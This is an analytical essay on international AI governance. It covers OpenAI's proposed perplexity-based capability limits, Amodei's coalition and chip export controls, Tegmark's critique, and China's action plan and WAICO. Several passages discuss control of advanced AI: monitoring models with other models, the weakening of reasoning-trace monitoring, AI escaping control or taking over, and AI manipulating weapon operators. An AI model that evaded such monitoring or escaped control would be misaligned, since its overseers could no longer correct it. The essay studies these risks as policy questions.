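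When a system automates a task, a person chooses the goal and can check the result and stop the work. People give up authority when the system chooses the goal or when nobody can overrule it. Altman seems to accept a similar distinction. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as a headline, but their company sells systems that automate more and more.

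This distinction is harder to maintain in practice, as a contract from the same month illustrates. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, G42 and the UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership to use AI to help plan oil production. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC's experts will keep control of key decisions, so the AI will be automating tasks. But the company also expects comprehensive plans, which could take months, to be ready in hours. If the experts come to approve plans faster than they can study them, they will keep formal authority while the system makes most of the choices. A ministry could gradually end up in the same position, as Lazar and Pascal feared.

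Competition pushes organisations to hand more over to AI. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by thezvi, observed that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations which commit themselves to AI have done best and so keep handing more of themselves over to it. Amodei made a related point about his critics. He wrote that every company was releasing models that could automate more, and that some chief executives repeated slogans about human agency "without actually doing anything different in their products".

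Mowshowitz went further and claimed that no laboratory has a worked-out alternative to handover. He thinks most AI leaders know that people do not want handover, but have nothing better to offer than general talk of democracy and the hope that they will work something out, perhaps with help from wiser AI systems. Except for not building superintelligence at all, the other approaches he has seen look to him either worse or too unstable to last.

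Mowshowitz gives the example of Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, who wants people to stay in charge by monitoring AI systems and using well-behaved ones to keep dangerous ones in check. Barak concludes that this approach will fail on the present path. It would need a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz cannot know what companies plan in private, but his claim matches what they have published. Altman and Brockman's post at the end of the month did at least propose a cap.

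### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its makers had given it the right aims. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

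To place the thresholds they suggested using perplexity, together with other tests. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens they calculate

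log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability of each actual token)

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower scores mean better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Eight days earlier, Pachocki had argued for the measure and published OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's models showed major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once their log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and at about 0.76 one of them began to solve problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but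 says he does not know what they will be.

He proposes that developers agree on a score and not go beyond it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Researchers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Brockman warned in November that this may become less effective, because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to that method. He did not set a first limit or a date.

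Perplexity is an attractive measure because it tracks the part of AI development that worries Pachocki most. He thinks AI could produce an avalanche of improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as early as 2027. A limit on compute would miss much of this, since better methods get more out of the same chips. A staff member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a personal capacity. He was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone.

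However, a limit based only on perplexity would barely register some major advances. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems, mostly through training that came after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that the score leaves out such advances, so the other tests that Altman and Brockman mention would have to detect many of them.

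Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers use different data and split text into tokens differently. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which rivals do not have. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief raises this problem, and researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

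The measure also does not match the first principle. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but Pachocki's figures compare models with one another, and OpenAI has given no human score on the same scale. OpenAI could use perplexity to show that a new model has moved well past the last one, but not how far it has moved past its users, so someone would still have to judge what each score means for human control. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but they propose no procedure for deciding.

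They did accept that the limits might rule the technology out. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they called on every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had similarly delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. These pauses show that the companies will sometimes accept delay, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for good while others continued.

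### What stayed the same, and the problem of closed models

The November proposal revives one idea that Altman floated in 2023, a cap on capability growth. But the earlier proposal also relied on an international inspectorate, and suggested tracking compute and energy to make inspection feasible. In 2026 Altman and Brockman asked for common standards without naming anyone who would enforce them.

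Altman's main remedy has changed least. Whether the danger comes from a bad actor, a foreign state or a rival company, he wants to put AI into more people's hands and build more data centres. In *Our principles*, he wrote that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of compute and pushing to build around the world in order to bring prosperity to everyone. In their November post, he and Brockman still wrote that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security, and that developers must continue to compete nationally as well as commercially.

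This remedy conflicts with the way OpenAI controls its strongest models, whose weights it does not release. Rehak objects that this kind of access is a lease, and the objection applies especially to a company that warns against a small handful of companies controlling superintelligence. Even if OpenAI gave everyone on earth an account, it would still decide what the model refuses, what it costs and when to withdraw it.

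Altman could answer that addressing his newer worry requires closed models. A developer can pause, monitor or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. The September pause would have achieved little if anyone could have downloaded the models. This is a serious defence, but it means that the two dangers he described at the UN require opposite measures, because spreading control of the models makes it harder for one company to dominate but also harder for anyone to enforce a limit.

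He acknowledged part of the problem in *Our principles*, writing that OpenAI might at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. He also called OpenAI's early worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2 misplaced, though he concluded that it should release products in stages, not that it should publish the weights of stronger models. So far OpenAI has mostly decided for itself where to trade empowerment for resilience, including in the localisation rules and the September pause. By the standard he set in April, AI laboratories should not make such decisions alone.

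## Can a coalition of democracies keep the lead, as Dario Amodei proposes?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with Altman's 2024 op-ed that democracies must lead in AI, but he wants to protect that lead mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. American companies are ahead, but published measurements suggest they lead by months, and Amodei's argument is most convincing for a lead of years.

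### From entente to coalition

Amodei proposed the plan in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", calling it an "entente", or alliance. Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quotes the central passage in order to attack it. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would turn the resulting lead into "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to stop competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

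Amodei proposed six principles for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Members would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control, so that companies could follow compatible standards everywhere. They would spread AI's benefits faster among themselves, for example by aligning how they approve medicines so that drugs designed with AI reach patients sooner. They would defend one another with AI-led cyberdefence, drones and shared intelligence, and they would cooperate if AI caused a wave of unemployment. Every member would also have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it at home.

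The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition will still be in the strongest position to contain and outcompete the repressive governments left outside.

The rule against repression fills the gap in Altman's approach that OpenAI's deal with the UAE had exposed. But Amodei also writes that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he doesn't say who would decide whether a member had broken the rule. The rule would be hardest to enforce against the coalition's strongest member. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei ranked democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he feared, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead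 of AI companies, and noted that safeguards were already eroding in some democracies. If safeguards eroded in the United States, its allies would have to discipline the country that controls most of their AI.

### Why the plan depends on chips

Amodei made his main case for withholding chips in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, which came close to the best American models in some respects at lower cost, and some people concluded that export controls did not work.

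His answer starts from scaling laws, the observation that more training compute gives steadily better results. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. If someone then finds a method that halves the compute required, the 40 percent model costs $5 million. Companies spend the saving on better training runs because a smarter model is worth so much. Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given ability by a factor of about four each year, while spending on training kept rising. On this view, a cheap Chinese model is no reason to relax the controls, because China can now do more with each chip.

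Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China could not get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. The technology news site 404 Media objected that an American AI future and a Chinese one were not the only choices.

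By then the controls had already changed several times. Gregory Allen explained in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, responded by making the H800, a degraded version of its H100, for the Chinese market. The US government banned the H800 a year later. According to reports that Amodei considered credible but unconfirmed, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s. The H800s had probably arrived before the ban, the H20s were less capable chips that were still legal, and the H100s must have been smuggled.

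Amodei took this mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. He accepted that smugglers could hide a billion-dollar trade but doubted they could hide one of ten or a hundred billion.

Export controls can only delay China, and they may also encourage it to build its own industry. Amodei said so in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He put Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, about four years behind Nvidia and expected the gap to close over ten or twenty years. This doesn't trouble him much, because he expects the decisive period to come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 should see the policy differently, because by then China might have a complete supply chain of its own, which Washington could not cut off.

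### A hundred million virtual experts

Amodei calls the AI he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the June 2026 essay, he imagines 100 million of these virtual experts, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research, intelligence and general science.

Each expert is a running copy of a model, so the size of this workforce depends on how many chips a country has. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, it might run 100 million experts while the other runs 10 million. If the first country then assigns 10 million experts to drone manufacture, the second can match it only by assigning all of its own, leaving none for strategy, weapons or intelligence. Stealing the model's weights doesn't solve this problem, because the country that steals them still needs chips to run them.

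Amodei also writes that a country with powerful AI, facing one that is three years behind, could be like US Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. He does not derive the three-year figure, but in support he points out that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. He also expects the leader's AI to help design its successor, in which case a lead could grow by itself.

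The comparison leaves out what the experts would need to win a war. The Marines already had their rifles, but a virtual weapons designer needs factories, materials and time for tests, and Amodei counts China's industrial base among its strengths. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a country that is losing every other contest can still threaten to use them. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but says the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. That is a good reason to worry about a three-year lag, but it doesn't show that the lag would be decisive.

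### How large is the lead?

Several recent measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. They roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China, because the strongest closed models are American and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap between open and closed models at three months and about 7 points.

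The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at cyber skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, but it may have stopped narrowing since AISI's study. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

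The gap may be larger on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The test measures how far a model gets toward a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

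All of these gaps are far smaller than the three-year lag in Amodei's example. Four months is a ninth of that lag, and seven months is about a fifth. Amodei doesn't claim that the United States has a three-year lead now, and a few months could matter much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly. But his plan requires the coalition either to widen the gap considerably or to reach self-improving AI first and keep China from following.

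### What have export controls achieved?

Chinese developers are only months behind after four years of chip controls, but this doesn't show that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how close the developers would be if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. They may also have narrowed the gap by means that chip controls don't block, such as distilling American models. Comparing released models can also make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, because a Chinese company may keep its strongest model to itself and American companies sometimes do, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

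In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older. He expected export controls to greatly widen the difference in computing power with the next generation of data centres. Sixteen months later Epoch AI measured a gap of four months. The two estimates use different methods, so they are weak evidence that the gap has shrunk, but they give no sign that it has grown toward years.

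The controls might have a larger effect that these tests cannot detect, because capability tests measure how good a country's best model is, not how many copies the country can run. A Chinese company might train a model close to the frontier but have too few chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or run a million copies to do research. If Amodei's picture of 100 million experts is right, that shortage could matter more than a four-month lag. Counts of chips and data centres would be better evidence of this shortage than test scores.

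### Spreading technology or withholding it

Altman and Amodei both want American technology to reach allies, and both accept some export controls. According to The Next Web, they differ in emphasis. Altman talks about spreading AI to win, while Amodei talks about withholding the chips that make it possible.

Amodei rejects the idea that America wins by "spreading our tech stack around the world". He compares selling chips to China for that reason to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks the idea's proponents treat AI as an ordinary export industry, like telecommunications, when it could become the main source of military and economic power.

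OpenAI and Amodei differ most in their advice on countries between the two camps. OpenAI argued for building in the UAE because such countries will otherwise turn to China. Amodei answered at the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese chips are quite inferior, so a country that turns to China gets much less. He supported a late Biden administration rule that would have let these countries have large numbers of American chips if the companies hosting the chips could guarantee that China would not benefit. He preferred to build the largest data centres in the United States or allied countries, because a government with divided loyalties could seize one and change sides.

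Who is right depends partly on how good Huawei's chips are. As long as Huawei is years behind, the United States can set strict conditions and most countries will still want American chips. The better Huawei's chips become, the more Washington loses by refusing exports, and the stronger Altman's argument gets.

Both men also hold positions that benefit their companies. OpenAI gains if the world wants American models, and Anthropic gains if caution is a commercial advantage. The Next Web makes this point about both companies, and it gives no reason to trust one over the other.

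### Can anyone win the race?

Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also studies AI safety, thinks the plan is mistaken even for someone who cares only about American security. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose disastrously if either one builds it. His reason is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race as well, and both will neglect safety to go faster.

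He anticipates the objection that some company may have a secret plan for keeping AGI under control. He argues that such a company would have every reason to publish it, because if it lost the race, it would be far better off if humans controlled the rival's AGI than if nobody did.

In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei shared the fear of a race. But he thinks the most dangerous position is one in which the two sides are level and neither can risk slowing down. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States say that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". A country can stay ahead by speeding up, but that leaves less time for care. Export controls widen the gap by holding back the rival, without reducing that time. If the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months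 of its lead to make its own systems safe. American companies could all do this together because one law can bind them, but no law binds both the United States and China. Amodei admitted that the plan might be futile.

This is a serious reply, and it explains why someone worried about safety would favour chip controls. But if the lead is four to seven months, a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. The coalition would then have to shorten the delay, widen the lead, or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei doubted that China could be persuaded. He thought treaties might make things ten percent safer, and that two superpowers would stop only if they had compelling evidence of a danger to everyone. By September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he was calling for companies to coordinate how fast they advance.

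Tegmark proposes that each country develop only "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular purposes. Governments would set safety standards, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and nobody could deploy AGI until its makers gave quantitative guarantees. He compares this to the approval of jet engines, which requires a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. The standards would have to cover developing AGI as well as selling it, since an uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone sold it. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow.

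Tegmark's plan works if both governments believe that nobody can control AGI. If either believes that it can control AGI, or that the other is cheating, it has a strong reason to continue in secret. Amodei's plan works if control is difficult but achievable with a few more months of work. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard control is, which neither can demonstrate. They also weigh the dangers differently. Amodei fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, while Tegmark thinks that trying to prevent such a dictatorship is more likely to end in an AI takeover.

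### How the coalition looks from Beijing

A government may arm itself only for defence and still frighten its neighbours, who cannot be sure of its intentions and arm themselves in response. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, because each side's efforts to become safer can leave both in more danger. The American magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of overlooking it and of reducing world politics to good democracies that must stop bad autocracies. The magazine also objects to his focus on China's form of government. It argues that a state can repress its own citizens without threatening other countries, so Americans should ask whether China is aggressive abroad.

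Amodei had answered some of this in January 2025, when he wrote that China's government had behaved aggressively on the world stage and that the controls were meant to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

Officials in Beijing can also read Amodei's other work, in which he has recommended that democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and raised the possibility that autocracy becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that the coalition threatens the party's survival, whatever its founders intend. The Decoder titled its report on the June essay *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and the comparison is fair.

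His premise about the three-year lag makes the dilemma worse. If being three years behind is like fighting Marines with swords, a government that is falling behind has reason to take almost any risk to avoid that position, including theft, sabotage or an attack on the factories that supply its rival. Democracies may still be right to keep their lead, since a country that holds back alone may lose to one that does not. But the danger of provoking a rival is a reason to favour measures that protect without threatening, such as better cyberdefence and tighter security for model weights, and to avoid presenting the whole plan as a route to military superiority.

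### Rules written by a few

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but thinks the international half of his plan is too narrow. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. In his view, preventing one requires inspections wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition distrusts, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan observes that developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and a body broader than any one coalition to certify and, where necessary, restrict the most dangerous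 systems.

Amodei could reply that a small group can start now, while a universal one may take decades. He also makes an exception for biological weapons, where he sees some chance of worldwide restraint because even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism. Ryan acknowledges that negotiators spent about ten years on an inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, only for the United States to reject the draft and end the talks in 2001. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early. But because a democracy ended those talks, a coalition led by the same country would need to show that it accepts inspection of its own laboratories.

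Ryan's preferred model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, backed by International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Most countries joined anyway, partly because it promised them help with civilian nuclear power. That supports Amodei's belief that benefits can persuade countries to accept rules that favour the leaders. But the Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty while it was America's main rival, whereas under Amodei's plan China could join only by accepting standards its rivals had already written.

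## What do China and countries outside both camps propose?

China wants every government to help write the rules for AI from the start, and rejects the idea that like-minded countries should write them and admit others later. It wants the United Nations at the centre and each state free to regulate AI at home as it sees fit. So far the proposal invites states to take part but places few obligations on them, and it leaves open how anyone would stop a government or company from building a dangerous model.

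### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China set out its position in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published on 26 July 2025. Premier Li Qiang presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a few days after the White House released its own AI plan. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) traces the Chinese plan to an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023.

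Most of the plan's 13 points concern development. It describes AI as an "international public good" and calls for data centres, clean power and networks around the world, with help for the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Under the plan, countries that lead in AI should set up joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets with those that do not. The plan also supports cross-border open-source communities.

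China's plan calls for global rules that respect national sovereignty and differences in development, which would let each state decide what AI may do on its own territory. A small country could use this principle to resist the values built into a foreign company's chatbot, but a repressive government could also use it to dismiss complaints about surveillance. Unlike Amodei's proposed coalition, China's plan does not require participants to reject AI-powered repression.

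Under the plan, the UN would be "the main channel" between states. The plan supports two new UN bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly (2025) set the terms for both a month later, in resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence without prescribing policy, and governments and others discuss it at the dialogue. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop.

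The safety section includes proposals for risk tests, oversight that varies with the level of risk, and joint planning for emergencies. The most practical suggestion, in the section on helping developing countries, is for "mutual recognition platforms", through which one country could accept another's safety assessments. That would spare poorer countries from testing every model themselves, but they would have to trust the country that did the testing.

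None of this is binding. The points begin with phrases such as "we need to" and "we encourage", and the plan contains no deadlines, budget or penalties. Placing the UN at the centre would do little by itself to change that. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so poorer states can easily form a majority, but Assembly resolutions generally do not oblige states to act. The Security Council can impose obligations, but China and the United States can each veto them. Under UN leadership, other countries would have a say in the rules but could not force the two leading AI powers to follow them.

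The plan also calls for countries to remove "technology barriers", which in practice mainly means American export controls. But it would free only "non-sensitive" technology, and the United States already defends its controls by saying that advanced chips are sensitive. China also uses export controls. It had banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban, and in November 2026 that suspension was about to expire, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

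### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a new international organisation at the 2025 conference, as Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reported. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish this organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city.

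MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the organization's founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The total later reached 38.

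The membership does not fit Altman's two futures well. Several founders are authoritarian states, but Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, also signed. Signing does not put them in a Chinese bloc, since none of the published accounts describes a requirement to give up American chips or models.

In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun. It is less clear when the agreement takes effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, which may be a mix-up. Members had already held a first summit in Beijing by then, where Iran asked for a department of AI ethics and affordable access to computing power and models, according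 to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

According to Клерк.ру, WAICO is to help countries exchange technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and teaching, and bring AI into industry and medicine. These are the tasks of a development agency. The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that WAICO is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but does not mention voting, inspections or limits on developers.

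China's influence in the organisation will depend heavily on the voting rules. If every member has one vote, the poorer countries could outvote China. If the organisation works by consensus, or if Beijing pays most of the budget and chooses the staff, China will have much more influence than a single vote would give it. It already has the advantages of a founder and host. It is also the depositary, which keeps the treaty and receives other states' notices of acceptance, but that role is clerical.

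WAICO also fits poorly with the 2025 plan, which treats the UN as the main channel. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, presents WAICO as a push to shape global rules outside the UN system. According to the Russian account, WAICO will use the UN as its central platform. Both can be true of a separate organisation that promises to work with the UN, but if governments start making decisions in Shanghai, the UN will no longer be the main channel.

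### Openness abroad, control at home

Chinese companies have done more than the government's plans to give other countries access to powerful AI. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 at about the time of the WAICO signing. The companies have their own reasons for doing this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only briefly, and that secrecy could not stop others from catching up with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and their experience, and that publishing its work helped attract good engineers. He said the company would stay open, and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

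Liang's argument was about competition and talent, and he did not claim that the public should control AI. A company that publishes its weights for commercial reasons may stop when those reasons change, but a ministry in a poor country could keep using the copies it already had.

Inside China, the same companies answer to the state for their models' output. Since August 2023, the government's interim rules on generative AI have required services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or endangers national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

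The state has kept adding to these duties. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes rules on labelling AI-generated material and a draft on the ethical management of AI, which the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued on 22 August 2025.

The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company offers only abroad. Someone in Nairobi who runs DeepSeek's weights on a local server has no legal duty to uphold socialist values. But if the developer trained the model to satisfy Chinese regulators before publishing it, some of the restrictions can remain in the weights.

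China therefore offers openness in two of the senses that Seger and colleagues distinguish, by letting others use its AI and develop it further. The Communist Party still governs AI in China, and other governments govern it in their own countries. Voters have a say only if the country adopting the model already holds elections.

### A better deal for poorer countries?

Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South. Liu Dian's *A new paradigm* (2025), an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, praises the 2025 plan as a forward-looking framework that combines a philosophy of governance with institutions and practical steps. Praise in state media is weak evidence, but foreign leaders have also welcomed the offer. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Kazakhstan's president said WAICO could become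 a leading institution in shaping AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a say.

A government can accept this argument without trusting Beijing. WAICO lets developing countries sign as founders, which addresses Ryan's complaint that Amodei's plan gives them a passive role. It also does not require members to be democracies. For a country with few chips and no prospect of training a frontier model, a free Chinese model and a vote at WAICO in Shanghai may be worth more than a promise of joining an American coalition later.

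ANSI, however, thinks the 2025 plan shows China's ambition to shape global AI governance at a time of growing technological competition. The Italian newspaper La Verità expressed the same suspicion in a headline, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe lags behind"). A country can gain such influence without coercion. If officials train in China, build on Chinese models and write their standards in a body that China hosts, they will tend to adopt Chinese assumptions about what AI should be allowed to say, much as Altman expected American exports to carry American values.

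These two accounts are compatible, since aid often serves the donor. The amounts promised are a better test than the speeches, and so far they are small. China Economic Review reports that Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. If these were split evenly among WAICO's other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. That could train the staff of a small regulator but would do little for a country's shortage of compute.

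A broader Chinese plan for cooperation abroad, issued on 17 July 2026, covers access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China probably can't be generous with advanced chips while its own companies are short of them. Open-weight models are easier to give away because each extra copy costs the developer almost nothing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

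China was also negotiating directly with the United States while it was inviting other countries to Shanghai. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue these talks and create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

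The two sides describe the arrangement differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, referred to "AI dialogue mechanisms" (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*).

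The American name is misleading because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, and the talks concern models that exist or soon will. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

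It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said the dialogue would advance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. NDTV noted soon after the meeting that Washington had not yet published its own account.

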